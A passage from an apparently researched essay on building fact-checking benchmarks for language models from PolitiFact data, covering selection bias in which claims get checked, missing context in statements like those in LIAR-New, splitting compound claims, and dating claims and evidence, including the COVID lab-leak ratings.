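The two experts in the AFaCTA study disagreed mainly about how specific a sentence has to be. One governor called a federal vaccination plan "an un-American, outrageous breach of our federal law". The experts settled on opinion because the governor named no law and lawyers might disagree, even though whether something breaks the law sounds checkable. Another governor said the past two years had been "especially trying for our medical professionals". They accepted this apparent remark about feelings as a claim, because data on workload and stress could support it.

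Another governor said he or she had promised that the state's roads would be "the envy of the nation". The experts accepted this sentence too, because someone could compare the state's roads with those elsewhere. That reasoning seems hard to reconcile with the Birmingham examples. The governor didn't say whether other states should envy the roads' smoothness, their safety or their lack of traffic. A better reason for accepting the sentence may be that someone could check whether the governor made the promise.

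Vague quantities cause a similar problem. "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet" counts as a claim in the final labels. A researcher could look up poverty rates or household debt, but no statistic can establish what number of people is too many. In a memory test, this sentence would be as hard to score fairly as Haley's claim about Boeing.

### Giving models the annotators' instructions

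Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested whether a model labels sentences better when it gets the same written instructions as the people whose labels it has to match. They used five datasets and prompts that ranged from a bare question to nearly the full guidelines with examples. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more of the claims and falls when it raises false alarms.

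Fuller instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's score for finding factual claims from 0.83 to 0.92 on ClaimBuster, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.56 on the governors' speeches. A model would get 0.78 on the speeches by calling every sentence a claim. Under the fullest instructions, all three models in the study got the same 65 sentences wrong, each time by rejecting a sentence that the experts had accepted, such as "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet". The guidelines stress specificity, and the models seem to have applied this more strictly than the people who wrote them. Giving GPT-4 Turbo the neighbouring sentences as well raised its score on the speeches to 0.73.

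The improvement on ClaimBuster may also be smaller than it appears. The dataset has been public for years, and Majer and Šnajder suspect that the GPT models had seen it in training.

Newer models still have trouble identifying which sentences are worth checking. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, after giving both models a set of criteria and six examples. Both scored about 0.90 on the sentences not worth checking. On the check-worthy ones, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63.

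These scores are lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.93 for check-worthy sentences in the earlier study, but the tests were quite different. Majer and Šnajder used 1,032 sentences on which three experts had agreed, which makes them easier to classify, and they gave the model ClaimBuster's own definitions. Amatya and colleagues used majority labels and wrote their own criteria.

They also tried correcting the models with labeled examples. For each new sentence, their method finds the most similar human-labeled sentences, calculates the model's average error on them, and adds that to the model's score. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.63 to about 0.72, while GPT-5.2 gained only a point or two. So some of the difficulty comes from the annotators' habits, which a model can partly learn from examples.

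Two sentences from those debates illustrate these habits. Hillary Clinton said, "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state," and Donald Trump said, "I have no loans from Russia." Both are factual claims, but only Trump's is labeled check-worthy. Anybody who followed the campaign would understand why journalists cared about his loans, but the reason isn't in the sentence itself. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, got both sentences wrong, and the correction did not help.

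Training on labeled examples helps more generally. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) compared models across 16 languages, and those with this extra training consistently beat language models that worked from instructions alone.

### What a fact-checker's silence tells researchers

Researchers can label a sentence check-worthy if a fact-checker has covered it, which avoids the need for a definition. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) did this using annotations of the 2016 debates by nine news and fact-checking organisations. But a sentence the fact-checkers skipped may still be check-worthy, because politicians repeat themselves and fact-checkers usually comment on a claim only once. The organisers of a shared test, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018), had to mark the repetitions in the transcripts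 themselves.

Fact-checkers also skip many claims that nobody repeats. For *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), two experts relabeled 100 statements from political speeches that a model had ranked most worth checking. Both judged many more of them worth checking than the fact-checkers had chosen.

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues installed their program in Full Fact's newsroom to highlight claims in live transcripts, and watched four sessions. The program caught every claim that the staff marked by hand, along with others that they ignored. The staff chose claims using their knowledge of the subject and the day's news, which the program didn't have.

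### How PolitiFact chooses

PolitiFact says that it cannot check everything, so it picks the "most newsworthy and significant" claims. Adair listed the questions its journalists ask in 2013:

- Does the statement rest on a verifiable fact? PolitiFact doesn't check opinions and allows politicians some exaggeration.
- Does it leave an impression that may mislead people?
- Is it significant, and not just a slip of the tongue?
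- Are other people likely to repeat it?
- Would a typical person hear it and wonder whether it is true?

Only the first question is about whether a statement can be checked. PolitiFact later made the second more direct. In *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, it reads, "Does the statement seem misleading or sound wrong?" Adair had already said in a 2009 television interview that PolitiFact would check a statement if "we think that an elected official or talk show host is wrong". Ballotpedia quotes the interview and also reports Graves's observation that FactCheck.org usually drops a claim once it turns out to be true.

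According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, the Washington Post monitored all of Trump's public statements during his first term and recorded only the false ones. PolitiFact selected his statements in its usual way and produced 938 ratings across its whole scale. A researcher who used only the Post's collection would have no true claims to test with.

PolitiFact's topics depend mostly on the news. When a reader complained in 2025 that the site was always about Trump, PolitiFact replied that his administration had been central to many major stories. It also mentioned its checks on AI-generated pictures of celebrities helping flood victims in Texas. Facebook and TikTok have influenced the mix too by sending PolitiFact posts they suspected were false, which helps explain why so many items in the archive have a "viral image" as their source.

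### Famous politicians and the question of party

Fact-checkers check some speakers far more than others. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks on every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Most members had none, and 20% of members accounted for 90% of the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders had more than all the members from 22 states combined. No member from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming had any.

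Members in leadership positions received about two more checks a year than other members, after controlling for party, social media activity and several other factors. Members who appeared more often in the news also received more checks. Farnsworth and Lichter similarly found that fact-checkers preferred to check congressional leaders and likely presidential candidates, as well as members who were more ideologically extreme than the middle of their party.

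Party itself made almost no difference to the number of checks. Greene and colleagues estimated that being a Republican added 0.03 checks a year, well within the margin of error, but their study left out presidents. PolitiFact says that it doesn't keep count by party but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly mislead. Both practices could lead it to check one party more than the other in a particular year.

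Even when journalists check equal numbers of statements from each party, they might choose a fairly ordinary sample from one and the most doubtful statements from the other. Smart Politics (2011) raised this concern, complaining that PolitiFact explained how it rated statements but not how it selected them. In *PARTISAN TILT*, a count for 2025 by the conservative media critics at NewsBusters, 110 of 130 checks on Republican officials ended on the false side of the scale, compared with 13 of 45 on Democrats.

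These figures, which NewsBusters takes as proof of bias, would look much the same if Republican officials had made more false statements that year, or if PolitiFact's staff had found more of their statements suspicious. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to rate a random sample of statements from both parties, including the dull ones.

### A sample of disputed statements

Journalists picked each claim that PolitiFact checked because it was prominent and doubtful. The claims are therefore not a random sample of the facts in American politics, and a model that gives the right verdict on 70% of a set of them does not necessarily know 70% of those facts.

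The preference for doubtful claims probably makes the test harder than a random sample would be. Facts that nobody disputes, such as which party a president belongs to, rarely get in. The true statements that do get in often sound odd. For example, Donald Rumsfeld claimed that wrestling was a favourite sport of Abraham Lincoln, and PolitiFact rated the claim True. Most people could easily get that wrong, and so could a model that relies on what sounds plausible.

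The preference for famous speakers has the opposite effect. Newspapers and websites write far more about Bernie Sanders than about a first-term representative from Wyoming, so a model has had more chances to learn about his claims. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do badly on the kinds of claims that less prominent politicians make, and the same caution applies to a model's score. Nobody has measured how far the two effects cancel out.

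Selection also makes a negative verdict a fairly safe guess, though how much this helps a model depends on the scoring. VeriTaS addresses this problem with its corrected claims. The speaker's name may also be a hint if some politicians' statements receive negative verdicts much more often than others'. A model could use both hints without knowing anything about the subject of the claim.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as all of them answer the same questions, though one model may still be better at exploiting the hints. Estimating models' political knowledge more generally would require a different sample. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers add claims from randomly chosen members of Congress, balanced by state and seniority. A system like AFaCTA could find the checkable sentences in those members' speeches cheaply enough, but somebody would then have to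 investigate each one, including claims that sound true and would interest almost no readers.

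## Making a statement understandable on its own

When PolitiFact's journalists rate a statement, they also consider the remarks before and after it, the question that prompted it and the point the speaker was trying to make. Adair listed these among the site's principles in 2013. Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, read a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles and found no serious problems in how the site handled this immediate context, though they gave it the benefit of the doubt where a link no longer worked. A memory test usually keeps only the statement and the rating. Researchers can partly make up for the missing context by decontextualising the statement, which means rewriting it so that people can understand it without the text around it.

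### What a quotation loses

LIAR, Wang's 2017 collection of PolitiFact statements, contains many that nobody could judge as they stand:

| Statement in LIAR | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|
| "I said no to these big bank bailouts" | Who is speaking, and which bailouts |
| "The president campaigned against this type of legislation" | Which president, and what legislation |
| "Four out of 10 homicides are committed by gun in this city" | Which city, and in what period |
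| "I am the only senator who turned down the state pension plan ..." | Which state's senators the speaker means |
| "I've been here almost every day" | Who, where, and what question or complaint the speaker was answering |
| "On banning earmarks" | What the claim is |

The last one is only a headline, and adding context would not make it a claim. The others were presumably clear to the people who heard them.

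All six come from a list that Pelrine and colleagues made after asking GPT-4 to score LIAR's 1,267 test statements from 0 (false) to 100 (true). GPT-4 gave no usable score for 69 statements. One of the researchers read all 69 and found that each either lacked essential information or made no claim. But GPT-4 didn't reliably withhold scores from such statements. On LIAR-New, the researchers' own collection of later PolitiFact statements, it declined to score only one, although people judged hundreds impossible to evaluate.

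### Possible, Hard and Impossible statements

Pelrine and colleagues sorted all 1,957 statements in LIAR-New by whether a model could reasonably evaluate them from the text and its own knowledge:

- Possible: the claim is clear, or the missing context doesn't make it difficult to evaluate. If someone reports that a named senator said at "the press conference" that the earth is flat, it hardly matters which press conference it was.
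- Hard: important context is missing, but an evaluation might still be possible. An example is "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", where a reader may be able to work out which cut the speaker meant.
- Impossible: nobody can recover the missing context, as in "The senator said the earth is flat", or the statement makes no claim at all.

The researchers had started with only two categories, Possible and Impossible. Two annotators each labeled half of the statements and then 100 from the other's half. They disagreed on 72 of those 200, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.31. The researchers therefore added the middle category and a third annotator, and all three annotators labeled every statement. A majority vote settled the milder disagreements. In 342 cases, one annotator had chosen Possible and another Impossible. The annotators reconsidered these cases and discussed the ones they still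 disagreed on.

The result was 927 Possible, 581 Hard and 449 Impossible statements. Under the earlier definition, 1,063 statements counted as Impossible, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the definition. Under either one, more than half of the statements were missing something important.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 each statement without the speaker or date and asked it to answer 1 (true) or 0 (false). They compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model they had trained on LIAR's statements and ratings. Macro-F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

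| Group | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 macro-F1 | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0% | 0.737 | 79.4% | 0.573 |
| Hard | 74.0% | 0.688 | 63.9% | 0.609 |
| Impossible | 71.0% | 0.585 | 83.6% | 0.715 |
| All | 81.2% | 0.688 | 75.8% | 0.640 |

Macro-F1 is a better guide than overall accuracy because about 85% of the statements have ratings on the false side of the scale. A program that always answered "false" would have a higher overall accuracy than GPT-4.

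GPT-4's scores fall as context disappears, which makes sense if it relies on factual knowledge, because knowledge of American politics helps little with a sentence about an unnamed senator. RoBERTa's macro-F1 rises instead, and its accuracy dips on the Hard statements but is highest on the Impossible ones. Removing the speaker's name can't make a statement easier to check against the facts, so RoBERTa was probably relying on something else, perhaps topics or phrases that usually went with a false rating in its training data.

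Two other results support this explanation. RoBERTa did better than random guessing on the LIAR statements that GPT-4 had declined to score, some of which make no claim. It also did badly on English articles from other fact-checking websites, where its accuracy on three labels was 50.0%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4. Those texts are longer than PolitiFact's statements, so unfamiliar wording may not be the only reason for the low accuracy.

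GPT-4 still got 71% of the Impossible statements right. When Pelrine and colleagues read a sample of its explanations, they found it had sometimes been lucky and had otherwise relied on general information or assumed the statement was about the United States. They suspected that language affects such assumptions, since "the president" in a French sentence might suggest the president of France. GPT-4 did worse overall on a French translation of the statements, but its accuracy on the Impossible ones rose slightly, to 73.9%, so the evidence for this idea is weak.

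Including Impossible statements in a memory test therefore makes a knowledgeable model look worse and can favor one that has learned patterns specific to the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy was almost 12 points higher than RoBERTa's on the Possible statements but only about five points higher on the whole set. Anyone using LIAR-New to measure knowledge should at least report results on the Possible statements separately.

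### Adding the speaker, place and date

The simplest remedy is to supply details that the fact-checker has already recorded. DeVerna and colleagues gave models the speaker's name with every claim, but not the date, which causes its own difficulties. The name shows whose record "I said no to these big bank bailouts" refers to, but the model still has to work out which bailouts. When the recorded source is "Facebook posts", it doesn't help the model identify the speaker.

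*Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) examined what was missing from LIAR-New's 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements. Three people picked the most important gap in each statement. Five kinds of gap covered 97.2% of the cases: a speaker or other person, a place, a text or subject that the statement mentions without identifying, a picture or recording, and a date or period.

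They then gave GPT-4 the speaker, place and date wherever PolitiFact's article supplied them, and allowed it to decline to judge. Its macro-F1 on the statements it judged rose from 0.718 to 0.796, but the share it judged rose only from 17% to 20%. Asking for the specific missing detail worked better. GPT-4 wrote a question, such as which four-year-old a claim about vaccines referred to, and a second copy of GPT-4 answered it from PolitiFact's article. Macro-F1 then reached 0.854, though GPT-4 still judged only 23% of the statements. When it had to judge every statement, the questions raised its score from 0.565 to about 0.69.

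LIAR-New dates from after GPT-4's main training cutoff, so the model may have declined to judge many statements because it lacked the relevant facts, not because they were still unclear. When it was given the whole article with the verdict removed, it judged 69% of the statements.

Some of the improvement may also have come from answers that gave away too much. For the statement that California had instituted a "bacon ban", GPT-4's question was only about the date, but the reply explained that the relevant part of Proposition 12, often called the bacon ban, had taken effect on January 1, 2022. That comes close to confirming the claim. Researchers who add context to a memory test have to avoid giving away the answer, which is easier when they add a name or a place than when they add an explanation.

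Some statements cannot be fixed this way. "Image shows Donald Trump's new Christmas card" requires the image. In a sample of 100 statements, the researchers judged a web search to be the wrong way to supply the missing context for 94% of those that depended on a picture or recording. A text-only memory test should probably leave such statements out.

### Splitting compound statements

Politicians often make several claims at once. PolitiFact's rule, according to Adair, is to look at the individual claims and then rate the overall accuracy. The rule doesn't specify how much each claim should count, so a researcher can't tell from the rating which claims were true.

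Nieminen and Sankari found that 279 of the 858 articles in their sample (33%) gave a single rating to a statement containing more than one claim. Compound statements are more common than this, because they didn't count those rated True if the article confirmed every part.

Some researchers argue that fact-checkers should split statements that combine several claims. If a politician says that an opponent is an immigrant and a former convict, and only one of these is true, a rating of Half True could leave readers thinking that both are half true. The case for splitting seems even stronger when testing a model's memory, since a single answer about both claims can't show which fact the model knew.

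But splitting can also remove the very thing that the fact-checker judged. Obama's claim about jobs in his 2012 State of the Union address shows how. He said that businesses had created more than three million jobs in 22 months, and more in the previous year than in any year since 2005. A researcher could prepare this for a test as follows:

1. Add the place. The jobs were in the United States.
2. Replace the relative dates. The "previous year" is 2011, and the 22 months are those before January 2012.
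3. Split the sentence. The first claim is that American businesses added more than three million jobs in the 22 months before January 2012. The second is that they added more jobs in 2011 than in any year since 2005.

Each claim now makes sense on its own, and Jacobson's figures support both. But PolitiFact's editors never rated the statement True. They also considered how much credit Obama was claiming for his own policies, an implication that came from the surrounding speech and is in neither claim.

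If the researcher copies the original rating to both claims, a model that correctly calls them true will be marked wrong twice. Labeling both claims True tests knowledge more fairly, but the labels are then the researcher's own reading of the article, and the test leaves out the part that the editors found difficult. Adding a third claim, that Obama's policies produced the jobs, would attribute to him a stronger assertion than he made.

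Nieminen and Sankari discuss a similar case in which a politician compares the average salaries of politicians and teachers. Both figures are accurate, but the fact-checker thinks the comparison is unfair. Nieminen and Sankari suggest rating a single claim about the comparison, so that nobody thinks the figures are wrong. The rated claim then includes the disputed point, but somebody has to recognise that point first.

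An implied claim is difficult to recognise without the fact-check. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022), Chen, Sriram and colleagues asked trained annotators to break more than 1,000 political claims into yes-or-no questions. The annotators could read the fact-checkers' explanations, so they could include questions about political context that the claim only implied. Models learned to write reasonable questions but had trouble predicting the implied ones from the claim alone. A model given only Obama's sentence would probably find the two claims about jobs and miss the implied one about credit.

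*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes the same limitation in general terms. A method of splitting claims may preserve their truth but lose what they imply. The survey also found no established criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth, and mixed evidence on whether splitting helps.

Some of that evidence comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which tested splitting in a task where models compare claims with a supplied document. Most claims split into two to four parts, and a claim counted as supported only if every part was. GPT-4's performance hardly changed and smaller specialised models had mixed results, while the cost rose two to four times. The task differs from answering from memory, where a model has no document. The scoring rule would still be a weakness for political claims, because Obama's statement would pass without any reservation.

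### Resolving references and rewriting

Even a single claim may need rewriting if it contains words like "they", "this plan" or "last year". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, developed a system called Claimify that does this with a language model. They designed it for checking chatbots' answers, but the steps would suit a speech too. Claimify goes through a text sentence by sentence, using the neighbouring sentences as context:

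1. Selection. The model drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes the unverifiable parts of others. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it should drop "iconic" and keep the numbers.
2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It rewrites the sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on what it means. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence.
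3. Decomposition. The model divides what is left into claims that make sense alone. It puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The second step is the most useful for building a test. If a speech has just named a law, the system can replace "these big bank bailouts" with that law's name. If the reference is unclear, the system drops the sentence instead of guessing. Metropolitansky and Larson believe that earlier methods either ignored such ambiguity or treated it as always resolvable. The brackets also let a person check the added details without rereading everything.

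The researchers judge the extracted claims by three criteria. Entailment means the claims must be true if the source text is true. Coverage means they include all the verifiable information and leave out anything unverifiable. Decontextualisation means each claim includes the context needed to understand it. The researchers chose not to require that each claim be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, splitting the claim that California banned plastic bags could eventually produce the claim that California exists.

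Their test of decontextualisation is unusual because most researchers ask people whether a claim is clear enough, and a claim can look clear but still mislead a fact-checker. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulation during a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation in health care and rate the claim false. Conversely, "the court" is vague in a sentence about the decision to halt Florida's recount and secure Bush's presidency, but only one court fits that description.

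Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ask whether the missing context would change the verdict. A model writes a full version of each claim, with as much context as possible, unless the claim already has it all. A search program then collects evidence for the short and the full version separately, and a model decides which evidence supports which version. The table gives the possible outcomes and how often each occurred for Claimify with Google Search:

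| Short version supported by its own evidence | Full version supported by its own evidence | Full version supported by the short version's evidence | Counted as | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context missing | – | – | Good | 16.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good | 47.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bad | 7.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Good | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | No | Bad | 6.5% |
| No | Yes | – | Bad | 5.0% |
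| No | No | – | Good | 10.8% |

The John Smith example belongs in the sixth row. The third row covers claims that get the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a program might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and then find evidence about a man who designs buildings.

About 81% of Claimify's claims had a good outcome, compared with 78% for each of three other extraction systems. With Bing's search engine, Claimify's lead over one of them was not statistically significant. Its lead was larger on coverage. When the researchers divided sentences into separate pieces of information, Claimify handled 87.9% of the pieces correctly, compared with 76.9% for the next best system. The source text supported 99% of Claimify's claims.

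These figures come from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which tend to be more explicit than politicians' statements. The same OpenAI model extracted the claims and did most of the judging, although people checked samples of its work. The criteria also don't cover what a speaker implies, so Claimify could extract Obama's two job figures perfectly and still miss the question of who deserves credit.

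To test memory, a researcher could adapt the comparison by asking a model about the short and full versions of each claim and counting how often the model's verdict changes. Frequent changes would suggest that the short versions leave out too much.

*TriQua* (2026) uses a simpler check. A language model reads only the extracted fact and lists words that point to something outside it, such as "the study" or "the decision". It then looks in the source for the missing name or date and marks the fact as incomplete if the source supplies it. Widely known things like the Moon are exempt. The check needs no search for evidence, but it would probably flag "the court" in the sentence about Florida, where the omission does no harm.

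Adding all the context can also cause problems. In the fourth row of the table, the search found support for the short version but not for the full one, even though the evidence it found supported both. *From Articles to Premises*, which rewrites evidence from PolitiFact's articles, aims to add as little context as possible. Adding little context is especially important when the rewriter can see the fact-check, as in VeriTaS.

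### How common the problem is

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 75 datasets and examined the quality of 45, including 36 datasets of short claims. They wanted to know how many claims were feasible to judge and whether a program could predict the labels from superficial clues.

Eight people rated the feasibility of 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each. They marked a claim as feasible if it gave enough context for a model to determine whether it was true, as feasible with web search if a search could fill the gaps, and as not feasible if it was too vague for even a search to help. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated another 300 claims per dataset. Each person and the model rated at least half of their claims as not feasible without a search.

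Search helped, but most datasets, including LIAR and LIAR-New, still fell short of the researchers' threshold of 75% feasible claims, which they considered generous. FEVER, whose claims crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia, was among the few that passed. Datasets made of whole paragraphs generally did better, presumably because longer texts contain more of the context needed to understand their references.

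These ratings are fairly rough. Pairs of annotators agreed on 76.9% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.52. Thibault and colleagues note that the majority isn't always right, because one annotator may think of a second reading that the others missed. For disputed claims, they used the midpoint between counting them all as feasible and counting them all as not feasible. The annotators saw only the statement, so a test that also supplies the speaker's name would have somewhat more usable claims than these ratings indicate. The researchers recommend adding dates, authors and longer extracts.

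GPT-4o with web search did better on datasets with more feasible claims, with a correlation of 0.56. But feasibility was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would get an individual claim right. A model can guess correctly about an unclear statement or make a mistake about a clear one.

Later work has tried to supply the context earlier. *ContextClaim* (2026) picks out the people, places and other things named in a statement and retrieves background on them before judging whether the statement is verifiable. This should help with a claim about a named law, but it can do little for "I've been here almost every day", which names nothing to look up. Orlovskiy and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is often impossible to write a useful search query without the context.

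Thibault and colleagues looked for superficial clues by training a simple classifier on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. The labels in six of the claim datasets were suspiciously easy to predict this way. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, all 2,584 tweets mentioning Harris were labeled "false", as were 99.6% of those mentioning Biden. A model trained on this collection could learn to label any tweet about Biden or Harris false. The researchers also tried to predict labels from dates alone, which works when true and false examples come from different periods. In Twitter16, another tweet collection, this gave a macro-F1 of 0.959.

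The PolitiFact datasets did much better on these checks. Common words predicted the labels no better than random guessing in either LIAR or LIAR-New. Dates gave a macro-F1 of only 0.537 in LIAR-New, and the researchers didn't run the date test on LIAR. These results are compatible with RoBERTa's success on the Impossible statements, because the word check used only 40 separate words, while RoBERTa can pick up on subtler clues such as rarer words, phrasing and combinations of words.

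Missing context can also make a good answer look wrong. Thibault and colleagues tested GPT-4 on LIAR-New with web search, which raised its macro-F1 from 0.636 to 0.697. Two of them then read 100 answers that disagreed with PolitiFact's label, along with the model's reasoning and PolitiFact's article. After discussion, they judged that 55 were not wrong, 30 were wrong and 15 were open to interpretation. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the statement didn't mention the video and was true by itself. Among 100 answers that matched the label, the two readers agreed that only one was wrong.

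These judgements were difficult, and the two readers initially agreed on only 60% of the disputed answers. They could also consider the model's reasoning, which a memory test that asks only for a label doesn't provide. Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random examples that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong, together with the original statements and labels. Any researcher could do this, and would easily notice a headline like "On banning earmarks".

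## Fixing the date of a claim and of the knowledge used to judge it

DeVerna and colleagues left out the date when they questioned the models. This doesn't matter for some claims, such as that wrestling was a favourite sport of Abraham Lincoln, because their truth doesn't change over time. But claims about prices, jobs or crime can become false within months, and some later become true again. To label such a claim properly, a researcher has to distinguish five dates.

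### Five dates for one claim

Suppose an American senator said "Unemployment is at its lowest in 50 years" on October 10, 2019, a fact-checker published an article about it four days later, and a researcher gave the claim to GPT-5.2 in March 2026. OpenAI gives August 2025 as that model's knowledge cutoff (Xu, Jin and colleagues, *LiveFact*, 2026).

| Date | In this example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
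| Period the claim is about | September 2019, compared with the 50 years before | Whether the claim is true |
| Day of the statement | October 10, 2019 | What "is" means, and which figures the speaker could have known |
| Day of the fact-check | October 14, 2019 | What the fact-checker could look up |
| Model's knowledge cutoff | August 2025 | What the model could have picked up in training |
| Day of the test | March 2026 | What the model may take "is" to mean if nobody gives it a date |

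The latest official unemployment rate that October was 3.5%, for September, and it had last been that low in December 1969, so the senator was right or nearly so. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed the rate to 14.7%, and the same sentence would have been badly wrong. In January 2023 the rate was 3.4%, the lowest since May 1969, so the sentence was true again.

If the test item contains only the sentence and the label "True", the model has to guess which month to judge, and it could be marked wrong even if it can state every monthly rate since 1969 correctly. It may link the quotation to 2019, use the last figures in its training data, or try to answer for March 2026, for which it has no data.

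In this case, adding a date easily fixes the problem. "In September 2019, US unemployment was at its lowest in about 50 years" has the same answer whenever someone runs the test, and a model only needs to have learned about 2019 and the decades before it.

The knowledge cutoff is the least certain of the five dates. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that separates the cutoff a company reports from the effective cutoff, the last date about which the model shows knowledge. The effective cutoff is often earlier, so a claim from the month before the reported cutoff may be as new to the model as one from the month after.

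### PolitiFact's timing rule

PolitiFact bases its rulings on "when a statement was made and on the information available at that time", as Adair put it in the site's principles. This is fair to speakers. The senator could not have known in October 2019 how unemployment would change the next spring, so that change shouldn't lower the rating.

The rule also implies that new evidence is no reason to change an old rating. PolitiFact adds a note marked "CORRECTION" for a factual error and "UPDATE" for a clarification or new information, and it reconvenes the three editors if a mistake might change the ruling. But the principles don't cover a rating that was reasonable when it was made and looks doubtful later because the experts have become less sure.

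PolitiFact faced this problem with the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. On September 15, 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News that the coronavirus "is a man-made virus created in the lab". Funke (2020) reported in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* that the virus's genetic structure ruled this out, citing a group of biologists and several health authorities. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire.

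On May 17, 2021, PolitiFact removed the article from its database. It explained in an editor's note that the article's sources had included researchers who asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that this assertion was now "more widely disputed". PolitiFact described Yan's claim as "unsupported by evidence and in dispute" and archived the original text pending a fuller review.

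The editors decided differently on an almost identical claim the same day. PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) had examined a February 2020 blog post that said scientists engineered the virus in a lab. In a new note on this article, the editors made the same admission about the sources but kept the rating at False because the claim still lacked evidence.

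A literal reading of the timing rule would have left both ratings unchanged. PolitiFact didn't say why it treated them differently, but the original articles had reached their verdicts in different ways. The February article found that the blog had no evidence for its story, which was still true in 2021. The September article called the claim ridiculous on the grounds that science had ruled it out. A finding that a claim lacks evidence may be more likely to hold up when expert opinion changes than a finding that the claim is impossible.

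### What Facebook's reversal meant

Facebook's treatment of the claim changed too. In September 2020 it labelled the clip of Yan's interview as false information, according to Funke's article, but left the clip up. In February 2021 it began deleting claims that the virus was man-made, The Washington Times (2021) reported. It stopped deleting them on May 26, 2021. Rosen (2020) attributes this decision to "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from health experts in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a company post that Facebook kept adding to.

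*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses this episode to introduce the problem of hindsight in fact-checking tests. It dates the removals to April 2020, which is probably ten months too early, since in September 2020 the company was still labelling a prominent example rather than removing it. An error like this is easy to make, and in a dataset it would attach the wrong evidence to the claim.

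In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 is man-made, but it never said that the claim had become true. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) describes the change as once again allowing debate. A researcher who used Facebook's decisions as labels would have "false" until May 2021 and no label afterwards.

The question has remained unsettled since then. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin of the pandemic. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the debate in July 2026. A recent model's training data probably includes the original fact-checks, the notes that qualified them and a government page that contradicts them. If the model answers that nobody has established where the virus came from, its answer is defensible but gets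 no credit on the February item, which is still labeled False.

The wording of a claim also matters. Yan said that people had made the virus. A natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it, and Funke wrote that the genetic evidence didn't exclude this. Shortening Yan's claim to "COVID-19 came from a lab" merges two claims that rest on different evidence.

### Changed facts and changed evidence

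Unemployment rose in 2020 and fell afterwards. The origin of the virus, by contrast, is a past event, and only the evidence and the experts' confidence in it have changed.

Once a claim about unemployment includes its month, its label can stay the same permanently. Adding "in 2019" to the laboratory claim doesn't have this effect, because what happened in 2019 is still uncertain. The researcher has to date the evidence instead, so that the label means "this is what the evidence supported by May 2021".

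Some claims are about a fixed fact whose official estimate later changes. The number of people out of work in April 2020 is fixed, but government statisticians have since revised the unemployment rate for that month from 14.7% to 14.8%. A tenth of a point seldom affects a verdict, but it can if the claim is about a record, and a researcher who recalculates labels from today's tables may mark a politician wrong for quoting the figure that was official at the time.

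A verdict can also change even when the facts and the evidence stay the same, as with Obama's jobs claim, so a dataset should record the date each verdict was copied. A copy of PolitiFact's database from early 2021 would list Yan's claim as Pants on Fire, but a copy from that summer would probably not include it.

### Whether models can place facts in time

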